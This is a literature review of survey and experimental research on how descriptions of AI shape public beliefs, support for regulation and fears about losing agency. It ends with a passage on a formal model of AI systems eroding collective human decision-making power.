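
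Agreement fell in every group because the statements changed. Before reading, people were asked about fairly mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards about more extreme ones, such as that people may be unable to switch AI off. This change affects the results for the warning, which the researchers tested only by comparing its readers' answers before and after, but not the comparison between human-like and plain wording, since everyone answered the same questions.

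A comparison with the other groups suggests that the warning raised concern about loss of control, although the Bayes factor was inconclusive. All five groups started at about the same level of agreement, but agreement fell by only 0.14 points among people who read the warning, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points after the warning and rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points after the other packets.

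The best evidence that the warning worked comes from the unchanged question about AI's effect on society. Ratings fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale among the 97 people who read the warning, and rose slightly in the other groups. A single reading session can therefore change people's opinions of AI. But the warning contained different facts and stories from the other packets, so its effect doesn't show which of them persuaded people. The researchers also left the warning's human-like language unedited.

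Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words, so the researchers could check whether people pick up human-like language from what they read. The researchers report strong evidence that people who read the warning used more human-like language afterwards, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, below their own threshold for even moderate evidence. For language models, they found strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that the human-like and plain packets had the same effect on people's writing.

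### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues found clear effects when they asked whether language models have thoughts and intentions, while Hou and colleagues found almost none when they asked about responsibility, control and safety. Human-like verbs could have made Hou's readers see more of a mind in AI without changing their answers, because none of the questions were about AI's mental capacities. This would fit the evidence on political metaphors, where wording had a much larger effect on beliefs than on attitudes. It would also fit the quiz with Theta, in which a video that changed beliefs about AI had little effect on how people used its answers.

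The descriptions also differed in strength. A companion video spent several minutes developing a role for AI, whereas the human-like packets scattered verbs such as "learn" and "understand" through articles about something else. Brugman and colleagues likewise found larger effects for metaphorical concepts than for metaphorical words. The companion video also presented the idea that a model could be a social partner, which some viewers may have taken as new information. Nobody has compared the same message on screen and on paper, so it is harder to tell whether video itself matters.

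People may also be easier to influence when they judge a single unfamiliar case. Readers of the story about AI art knew almost nothing about the system beyond what they had read, and they then assigned responsibility for that system's work. Participants in the experiment by Hou and colleagues read about language models or recommendation systems in general, then judged scenarios such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. To affect those judgements, the wording would have had to carry over from one system to another and compete with participants' existing views of AI, and 89% of them had used a chatbot.

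All these experiments measured the effect of one brief exposure. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might add up over years of headlines about what AI "thinks" and "wants". But people who hear those descriptions also use the products, and experience can weaken or reverse a first impression. Viewers of the companion video rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.83 if they hadn't yet worked with Theta and 5.41 if they had. In the travel experiment, one conversation was enough for the "toddler" to overtake the "executive". To find out whether repetition or experience has more influence, researchers would need to follow people for months while they hear one description and use the system it describes.

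## Whether these pictures change support for regulation

A literature search found no experiment that randomly assigned people descriptions of AI as a tool, a partner or a replacement and then measured support for oversight, although one may exist. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have told people about AI's benefits or harms, had them use ChatGPT for office tasks, or warned them about job losses, and then asked what governments should do. Some of these experiments changed opinions a little, but the new facts or experiences could have done so however people pictured AI. Hou and colleagues found that an explicit warning changed some opinions and that human-like wording had no clear effect, but their experiment didn't ask about regulation.

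The closest design is Scartascini's *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement* (2025), a survey experiment with 4,147 people in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. One group read a headline warning that AI could eliminate up to 60% of jobs. Another read that the changes would be gradual and that AI could automate only 5% of tasks, and a third read that AI would eliminate "meaningless" jobs. Everyone then chose between making firms keep their workers, taxing people with jobs to support the unemployed, and leaving the labour market alone. The public registry entry contains no results, and any results would be evidence about labour policy more than about checks on AI systems. The headlines also differ in their forecasts as well as their framing.

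### How much regulation people already want

Most people want rules for AI before a researcher shows them any message. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in South Africa and India.

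Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment to find out what people want regulation to achieve, which that question doesn't measure. Participants chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals about AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either public safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge of developing the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally.

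People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. This understates how much they cared about the aim, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose safety an estimated 60% of the time. They preferred governments over firms and international over national rules much less strongly, by about 3 points each. When people rated the proposals separately, even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale.

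Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was too small to be statistically significant. Some of them may want rules that help the industry grow. High support for "regulation" in a poll therefore does not necessarily mean high support for oversight.

People who saw AI as a greater risk supported regulation more and favoured safety by a wider margin. The margin was also wider among people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable or expected AI to affect them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that perceived risk shapes what people want from regulation. This is plausible, but they randomly varied only the proposals, so general caution could explain both the fear of AI and the support for regulation.

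Political ideology made no difference to support for regulation in the seven-country survey, but it did in a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed their answers to whether there should be legal requirements for AI. The answers depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. Describing AI differently is unlikely to change either.

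American polls also find high support. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026), based on a survey of almost 6,200 people, reports that most Americans support robust measures to regulate AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found more support for mandatory safety and security standards than for any alternative offered. The sponsors' choice of questions and alternatives may have raised these numbers, but the seven-country survey had no such sponsor and also found strong support.

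MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, which bears more directly on the tool frame, found that Americans support government regulation of AI and also believe it can "assist, enhance, and empower" people. People can evidently see AI as an extension of human ability and still want rules for it. However, one statement in the poll was about AI's "primary purpose", so some people who agreed with it may have been saying what AI should do rather than how they picture it now.

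### Messages about benefits and harms

In an early experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a one-sentence "social progress" message, which said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a one-sentence "Pandora's box" message, which said that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

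Bingaman and colleagues measured support for developing AI, funding research on it and not banning it. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 after a hopeful message, 2.41 after a frightening one and 2.50 with no message. The difference between the hopeful and frightening messages was small but statistically significant (d = 0.17), and neither message differed significantly from no message. The study didn't ask about regulation, and someone who wants more AI research may also want strict rules for what that research produces.

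The experiment also paired the messages with pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves. Support was highest (2.70) when people saw the hopeful message with the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) with the frightening message and the film villains. This suggests that words and pictures have more influence when they match, and the interaction between them was statistically significant. But the true effect is probably smaller than this gap of 0.48, which is between the highest and lowest of 16 averages, each from about 120 people. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 among that many groups.

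Longer messages can affect opinions about regulation. In May 2024, about 1,700 Americans read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, safety and education. Another 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. Those who read about the risks rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale than those who read only the definition. The article about benefits didn't significantly reduce the rating.

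The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but set no minimum for people who read only the definition. The article groups may therefore have contained a larger share of patient readers, who might have wanted more regulation anyway. That could have inflated the effect of the article about risks and hidden a reduction in support caused by the article about benefits.

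*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about one subject, AI's effect on energy use, with 2,142 Americans. The positive message described how AI can save energy in buildings, and the negative one described how much energy AI itself uses. A control group read no message. Some versions of the messages came from a scientist and others from a journalist, but the source made almost no difference.

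The messages had large effects on beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, but much smaller effects on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's ratings of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered them by 29.4. Support for regulation averaged 41.7 in the control group. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points, and the positive one lowered it by 4.2. The 5.4-point increase equals 2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, slightly less than the replacement text's effect in the invented X-ray trial.

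Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of each effect, so they used one-tailed tests. By that standard the negative message had a significant effect (p = 0.027) and the positive one didn't (p = 0.069). Under the more usual two-tailed test, neither message had a significant effect compared with no message. But the 9.7-point gap between the two messages is too large to put down to chance, so we can be fairly confident that people who read about AI's energy use wanted more regulation than people who read about its energy savings. We can be less sure how much each message contributed to that gap.

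In both cases, support for regulation changed by only about a fifth as much as beliefs about the environment. Political metaphors also influence beliefs more than policy preferences. Support changed more when the policy closely matched the message. The positive message raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because it had just described the technology that the subsidy would pay for.

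Both messages did more than rename AI. For example, someone who learns that AI uses as much electricity as some countries has a new reason to want environmental rules, even if they still think of AI as a tool.

### After using ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment on first-hand experience of AI. The researchers gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex document. They randomly encouraged about half the participants to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

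People encouraged to use ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to agree that the government should limit some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. On average, they were no more or less worried about losing their jobs.

Haslberger and colleagues didn't ask whether people thought of ChatGPT as a tool, a partner or something that could replace them, so their study can't show whether people who experience AI as an extension of their abilities see less need to control it. The participants gave the instructions and submitted the answers, and the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT found it useful. But someone who watched it rewrite an email in seconds could have seen it in any of these three ways.

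Self-selection can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because encouragement to use ChatGPT was assigned at random. It does limit whom the result applies to, since everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account at a time when most people had never used it. Only 30% of participants used ChatGPT at least once a week, though, and 23% said they never used it. The pattern was similar without the frequent users, although some results were no longer statistically significant. People who had refused to open an account might still have reacted differently.

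A more serious problem is that the tasks gave ChatGPT a good chance to be helpful and little chance to do harm. The tasks alone can't explain the difference between the groups, since both did the same work. But an applicant whom an AI system wrongly turns down for a loan also has first-hand experience of AI, and that experience would probably make them want more limits. Getting help of any kind may also have put people in a better mood, while the control group had to do without a program they could normally use.

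A further experiment could separate these explanations by comparing people who work alone with three other groups. One group would get help from a human assistant, another would direct ChatGPT step by step, and the third would watch ChatGPT complete the whole task. If only the people who directed ChatGPT became less supportive of limits, that would be good evidence that feeling in charge matters. If all three groups were less supportive than the people who worked alone, relief at having help would be a more likely explanation.

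The people who used ChatGPT became more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves slightly further to the left, so they hadn't turned against government in general. There was weaker evidence that they also became more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to gain from AI themselves but thought that others might lose. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. A question about "government intervention" that combined limits on AI with help for workers could have hidden both changes, because support for the two moved in opposite directions.

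### Warnings about replacement

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on job losses, which tested speeches by an invented politician. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024. In the control group, which read no speech, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and only 24% knew that language models work by prediction.

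In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Their written reasons included job losses, a need for regulation and general dislike of AI. A pessimistic speech, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic speech, which predicted new jobs and higher productivity, lowered it by 2.6 points. A balanced speech, which described both possibilities, raised it by 4.0 points.

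These effects may come partly from the policies each speech promised, as well as from its predictions. The pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, the optimistic one promised to promote automation and AI, and the balanced one promised both. Reading a promise to protect workers may make intervention sound sensible and lead someone to agree that politicians should intervene.

The speeches had less influence on which policies people wanted. Participants could choose any number of nine policies, including stronger rules on AI and social media, breaking up large technology firms, universal income, training and a tax on robots. All three speeches slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. Support for two narrower policies depended more on which speech participants read. Readers of the pessimistic and optimistic speeches differed clearly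 in their support for the robot tax, and the optimistic and balanced speeches increased support for tax credits for innovation.

Surprisingly, the optimistic speech increased support for regulation. Reading any speech may have made people think the subject needed a policy. Alternatively, the increase may be due to people dropping out. Participants had to answer questions about their speech correctly before they could continue, and the groups that read a speech were 16% to 20% smaller than the control group. If impatient people gave up, those who remained may have been more willing to choose several policies. Dropout does not explain the main result well, however, because the optimistic and pessimistic speeches moved demand for intervention in opposite directions.

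The effects on policy preferences didn't seem to last. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the original 9.3-point gap between the pessimistic-speech and optimistic-speech groups, but it could easily have missed a gap of 3 points.

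The speeches also had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. The pessimistic speech may therefore have raised support for intervention by making people worry about workers in general. Support for regulation in the seven-country survey likewise didn't depend on occupation. A threat to someone's own work may have a different effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

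Other experiments on job losses have had mixed results. Haslberger and colleagues describe a Spanish study by Gallego and others in which information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating people who lose out. They also describe studies by Zhang in which such information changed people's beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) found that news about technology's effects on jobs had only a modest average effect on support for regulation. People who knew more about technology responded strongly to the news about AI, perhaps because they better understood what it meant for particular jobs.

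People who hear about job losses sometimes want more government action, but they disagree about what kind. Some want to slow the technology down, some want to tax it and others want training for workers. Wiener and his contemporaries disagreed in much the same way about machines that replaced workers. A speaker who describes AI as a replacement for workers to win support for a particular rule will probably have to argue for that rule as well.

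### Why there is little room for change

When most people already support regulation, a message can't raise support by much. Someone who gives the highest possible rating before reading a warning can't give a higher one afterwards, even if the warning makes them more worried. If 64% are already in favour on a yes-or-no question, a message can win over only the other 36%. The pessimistic speech persuaded the equivalent of about one in five of them.

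But support that starts high has plenty of room to fall. If the limits of the scale were the only obstacle to changing support, messages about AI's benefits should have had larger effects than messages about its harms. The three experiments that tested both kinds of message and measured support for regulation or intervention show no sign of this.

| Messages | Outcome | Effect of stressing benefits | Effect of stressing harms |
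|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles | Importance of federal regulation, from 1 to 7 | No significant reduction | +0.21 |
| Environmental messages | Support for regulating AI companies, from −100 to 100 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Political speeches | Share who want politicians to intervene | −2.6 percentage points | +6.7 percentage points |

People may want regulation for several reasons, and hearing about AI's benefits doesn't necessarily address any of them. Someone who learns that AI can save energy may still worry about fraud, unemployment or surveillance. People can also find a product useful and want the government to regulate it, as many do with medicines and cars. If they see AI the same way, calling it a tool should do little to weaken support for oversight, because most people already expect rules for dangerous tools. Using ChatGPT did reduce support for limits, but those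 users experienced a benefit directly and may have come to find the technology less frightening.

Descriptions of AI may have more influence on harder choices. Nearly everyone can agree that AI "requires regulation" while imagining different rules. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between safety and innovation, the split was closer to 60–40, which leaves more room for change in both directions. People might divide more evenly still over whether a regulator should be able to suspend a useful product, or whether a human must approve every decision at greater cost. Researchers testing the tool, partner and replacement frames would learn more from questions like these than from asking whether AI should be regulated.

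### From support to action

People can support AI regulation without caring about it as much as they care about prices or health care. Agreeing in a survey that politicians should regulate AI doesn't require anyone to give up something else they want. In the conjoint experiment, people had to choose between different rules for AI, but they didn't have to weigh those rules against other political issues.

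Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring priority by letting people sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one of three petitions, which called for promoting AI, protecting workers or doing both, but only about 3% of the sample signed. True commitment may be somewhat higher, because the link appeared only at the end of the survey and some people may not have wanted to sign in public.

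The pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention but had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign a petition. The optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign by 3.0 percentage points, and the balanced one reduced it by 3.5. Hearing about AI's benefits may make the matter seem less urgent, and people who hear both sides may be unsure what to ask for. Of the petition signatures people actually gave, 52% were for the balanced petition, 36% for the pessimistic one and 12% for the optimistic one, which suggests that many wanted a compromise.

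In the follow-up survey, about half the participants said they had become politically active on AI and automation or would become so. For most, this meant discussing the subject with family, friends and colleagues. Voters may also treat AI differently from other threats to jobs. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Borwein and others in which automation and AI didn't increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way moving jobs abroad did. A politician could therefore have little reason to campaign on AI regulation even if most voters want it.

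## Why people fear losing agency, and how they react

Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026 show that many people feel they are losing control of their lives to AI, or expect to. These people describe at least four kinds of loss and blame different parties for them, so the same oversight rule can feel like protection to one person and a further loss to another.

### Four things people fear losing

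*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting on the world. People can lose some of that capacity when software makes a choice for them, when they forget how to do something, when an employer stops needing them, or when others decide how society will use AI.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Of those surveyed, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024, and only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. 57% thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Even so, 73% would let AI help them with everyday tasks at least a little.

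In the same survey, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better. For solving problems, the figures were 38% and 29%. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that 56% worried about cognitive dependency, in which people rely on AI until they can't think for themselves. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews that a version of Claude conducted with 80,508 users in December 2025. One user, an Israeli lawyer who reviewed contracts with AI, wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

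In surveys, fears about standing at work usually appear as fears about jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the UK, *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) found that six in ten people expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, although people worried somewhat less about their own jobs. Standing also depends on whether others value what a person can do. A Colombian interviewed by Anthropic "used to be recognized as an excellent writer in Spanish", but saw little reason to spend time writing now that anyone could use AI.

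Someone with a secure job and undiminished skills may still have no say in how society uses AI, including whether their child's school adopts an AI tutor. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about developing and using AI, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts.

A remedy for one of these losses may do nothing for the others. A switch that turns off AI summaries gives people more control over what they read, but it won't restore a writer's reputation.

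### Who takes the agency away?

In Anthropic's interviews, 21.9% of interviewees raised concerns about autonomy and agency. That category includes concerns about AI systems making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and organisations forcing others to adopt AI, so we can't tell from the figure whom the interviewees blamed.

Some interviewees blamed AI for their loss of agency. A student in Japan said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line", and that even the student's own words no longer felt like a personal opinion. But only 6.7% of interviewees mentioned uncontrollable AI or other threats to humanity's existence. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article by a pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, similarly reports that voters choosing between two worries tend to pick economic disruption over AI falling out of human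 control.

In the pollster's focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was moving power towards companies and employers and away from workers like them. Business leaders had a similar worry, and 86% thought that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority for their business. They may feel as dependent on their software suppliers as their staff feel on them.

The number of people who blame regulators is harder to estimate. In Anthropic's interviews, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted, but this included complaints about companies' own safety measures and content filters. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of them distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. People who distrust a regulator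 may expect it to interfere too much, do too little, or do the job badly.

Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A law requiring a person to approve every electricity disconnection would take some control from the power company and give some to its customers, so calling it a loss or gain of control is incomplete without saying whose.

### Does a limit feel like a loss or like protection?

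One hypothesis links these fears to how people see AI. If it is right, people who see AI as an extension of themselves will see a restriction on AI as a restriction on what they can do, while people who expect AI to replace them will see oversight as protection. For example, if a regulator suspended a popular chatbot, the first group would feel that the government had taken away an ability, and the second would feel that it had stepped in on their behalf. The evidence for both parts of the hypothesis is indirect.

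A protest against OpenAI in August 2025 provides evidence about extension. The company had just made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users objected under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and described its removal as an attack on their right to choose their own tools.

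Lai tested whether posts that complained about lost choice also tended to make claims about rights. Claims about matters such as rights or consent appeared in 51.6% of the posts that used the most coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 14.9% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Posts that complained about lost choice weren't significantly more likely to express grief or attachment.

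This supports the hypothesis, but only weakly. The coercive group contained only 31 posts, and the whole collection came from 381 accounts. A person who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already starting to complain about their rights, so the link may partly reflect word choice. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to a companion and 13% expressed dependence on the model for work, which suggests that many protesters had lost something closer to a partner than a tool. They were also objecting to a company's decision, and might have reacted differently to a law.

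Studies of how much people use AI provide weaker support. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems that have subjective experience. But such a ban is an unusual policy about hypothetical systems, and enthusiasts may both use AI more and dislike bans. In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT for office tasks reduced support for limits. The experiment avoids this problem but didn't measure how people pictured the program.

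Anthropic's survey contains evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They were much less likely than others to say that AI development should slow down or stop, but 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. Their preferences in eight specific policy areas were almost the same as everyone else's. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, though the polling firm YouGov did the fieldwork. If heavy users see AI as part of their own ability, they seem to object more to losing it, or to waiting for a better version, than to rules for the companies that make it.

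Heavy use is a poor measure of how people think of AI. An employee may use it every day because her manager insists, and feel that it is replacing her. Some people also see AI as both an aid and a replacement. Among the freelance creative workers in Anthropic's interviews, 23% had already gained economically from AI and 17% had already felt less secure because of it. An illustrator who had experienced both could see the same restriction on AI as both a loss and a protection.

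Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people who fear replacement welcome oversight. In a study by Battiston and colleagues, a speech predicting job losses raised demand for political intervention, although the speaker also promised to protect workers. Experiments by Pauketat and colleagues give reason to doubt the idea, because describing an AI as autonomous made it seem more harmful but did not increase support for policies to restrain it. People who saw more harm tended to be more cautious about AI, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.58, but general wariness may explain both the perceived harm and the caution.

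Heavy users in Anthropic's survey worried less than the general public about every harm listed, including job loss, but wanted about as much government involvement. This also casts doubt on the idea that fear of replacement is the main reason people want oversight, because heavy users should then have wanted less of it. However, they trusted every institution more than other people did, which could explain why they didn't want less.

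*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared survey waves from before and after the boom. In the later wave, far fewer people wanted AI to make decisions with humans only able to intervene, except in hiring, where the share accepting that arrangement rose slightly, from 17.7% to 20.1%. Growing familiarity with generative AI evidently didn't make people content to give up control in general. But if fear of replacement were behind the trend, the rise for hiring would be odd, because hiring is the decision most closely connected with getting a job.

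### Machines as a threat to human identity

Psychologists studied a broader fear of replacement before ChatGPT. In a 2017 experiment, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed people a video about robots. Some participants learned that the robots could disregard human commands, and others that they could not. Those who saw the autonomous robots perceived a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more opposed to robotics research. Stein, Liebold and Ohler (2019), cited in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), likewise linked dislike of autonomous technology to concerns about control and human uniqueness.

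Psychologists call threats to jobs or safety "realistic", meaning tangible, and threats to identity or values "symbolic". Someone can feel a symbolic threat even when no job is at stake. For example, a retired translator may be troubled that a machine can translate poetry, and a guaranteed income wouldn't ease that concern.

Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Most participants probably had little experience of autonomous robots, and a machine that can ignore commands raises safety concerns that a letter-writing program doesn't. Generative AI may threaten people's sense of competence more directly, because it does things they were proud of doing themselves.

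*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) tested this kind of threat in two experiments based on short scenarios. One compared unrequested help with requested help, from either an AI or a person. Participants rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and said whether they would accept the help and use it again. The paper concludes that unrequested AI help can backfire because people find it threatening. However, the participants only imagined the situation. A worker who dislikes unrequested suggestions may also want to turn them off but have no opinion about regulation.

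### Three theories of how people react

Psychologists have at least three theories about what people do when they feel a loss of control or a serious threat. The theories predict different reactions to the same message, such as this invented leaflet: "AI is already making decisions about your life. You must stop using chatbots until the government has tested them."

In his 1966 theory of **reactance**, Jack Brehm argued that people try to restore a threatened freedom and that the forbidden option becomes more attractive to them. In an early experiment, Brehm and colleagues had students rate several records, then announced that one was unavailable. Students who had expected to choose a record to keep tended to rate the unavailable one more highly than before. Mazis, Settle and Leslie (1973) found a similar pattern after the Miami area banned detergents containing phosphates. Shoppers there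 thought more highly of the banned detergents' effectiveness than shoppers in Tampa, where they were still on sale.

The leaflet's "You must stop" should therefore annoy regular chatbot users, who may argue with it and come to value chatbots more. It shouldn't have this effect on people who never had the freedom it threatens. A woman whose bank assesses loans with AI didn't choose the system, so she loses no choice if a regulator suspends it. Reactance could even increase support for oversight. An employee whose manager orders her to use AI might welcome a rule that lets her refuse.

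In a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants, Rains (2013) found support for the view that reactance is a blend of anger and negative thoughts about the message. This helps establish that reactance exists and what it consists of, but it doesn't show that forceful messages usually make people do the opposite of what they're told.

Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) proposed a theory of compensatory control, in which people who feel less personal control give more support to outside powers that seem to keep the world in order, such as a government or a controlling God. They asked some participants to recall a pleasant event they had not controlled, and others to recall one they had. The first group expressed more belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, a similar reminder made people defend their country's social and political system more strongly. Across 67 countries,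 people who felt less control over their lives tended to support more government control.

By this theory, the leaflet's first sentence should lower readers' sense of control and make a regulator more appealing. The regulator's appeal depends on whether readers think the government acts on their behalf, and two-thirds of Americans don't trust it to regulate AI. Readers who distrust the government might prefer independent experts, or a company that promises to keep everything in order. Kay and colleagues also found that people defended the existing system, so a frightened reader might want institutions to stay as they are, which wouldn't help a campaign for a new agency.

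The experimental evidence for this theory has weakened. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and van Elk (2018) repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and found evidence that the reminder had no effect. In a meta-analysis, Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) found that reducing people's sense of control had little overall effect on belief in conspiracies, another supposed way to make the world seem orderly. People who feel powerless may still tend to want stronger government, but researchers can't assume that a message about powerlessness will make people want it.

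**Threat and efficacy.** Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) describes how people respond to frightening messages, and her early tests used warnings about AIDS. The model has three steps:

1. People judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems real, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could take it.
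3. If both answers are yes, they deal with the danger. If not, they deal with their fear, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulation.

The leaflet makes the threat sound serious, but its readers can't test chatbots themselves and may doubt that the government will. Such doubts are probably common. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in AI, while in Pew's, 67% didn't trust it to regulate AI. If both figures describe the same public, at least 38% of Americans want the government involved but don't trust it to do the job. Witte's model predicts that alarming messages will lead some of them to deny the danger.

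Meta-analyses support this model only in part: adding efficacy to a fear appeal seems to help, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that threat without efficacy leads to denial. Witte and Allen (2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when people also read that they could do something effective, and produced the most defensive reactions when they didn't. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled data from more than 27,000 people and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the messages recommended. Effects were about twice as large when a message included a statement about efficacy, but messages without one still worked to some extent, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. Most of this research was about health, where one person can often reduce their own risk, whereas no individual can make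 an AI developer test its models.

Each of the three theories could be right about different readers. A regular chatbot user might resent the leaflet, a loan applicant might want the regulator to act quickly, and someone who thinks nothing will work might throw the leaflet away. Averaging their responses could give a result near zero even though they reacted differently.

### When the feeling and the facts diverge

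The surveys and theories above are about how much control people feel they have. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models how much control people collectively have. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle the outcome if they agree. The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

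Suppose the five people on a bank's loan committee vote on loans by majority. Any three of them can decide an application, and there are ten possible groups of three, all human. If AI systems take two of the five seats, only one of the ten groups has no AI in it. If AI systems take a third seat, they can approve or reject a loan without any human votes.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people can lose collective agency:

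- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power, as on the loan committee.
- AI agenda control: AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

Even if the loan committee kept all five human members, an AI system could control its agenda by choosing which applications they saw. To track such changes, Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. At the model's end point, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum level of human participation in important decisions, and checking whether organisations could still return to human decision-making if necessary.

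The model can measure a loss of agency, but it doesn't show how much has occurred. Its end point, a single minimal coalition, isn't specific to AI, since a small group of human dictators could also form one. Distinguishing AI control from human dictatorship requires the model's third measure, who belongs to the coalitions.

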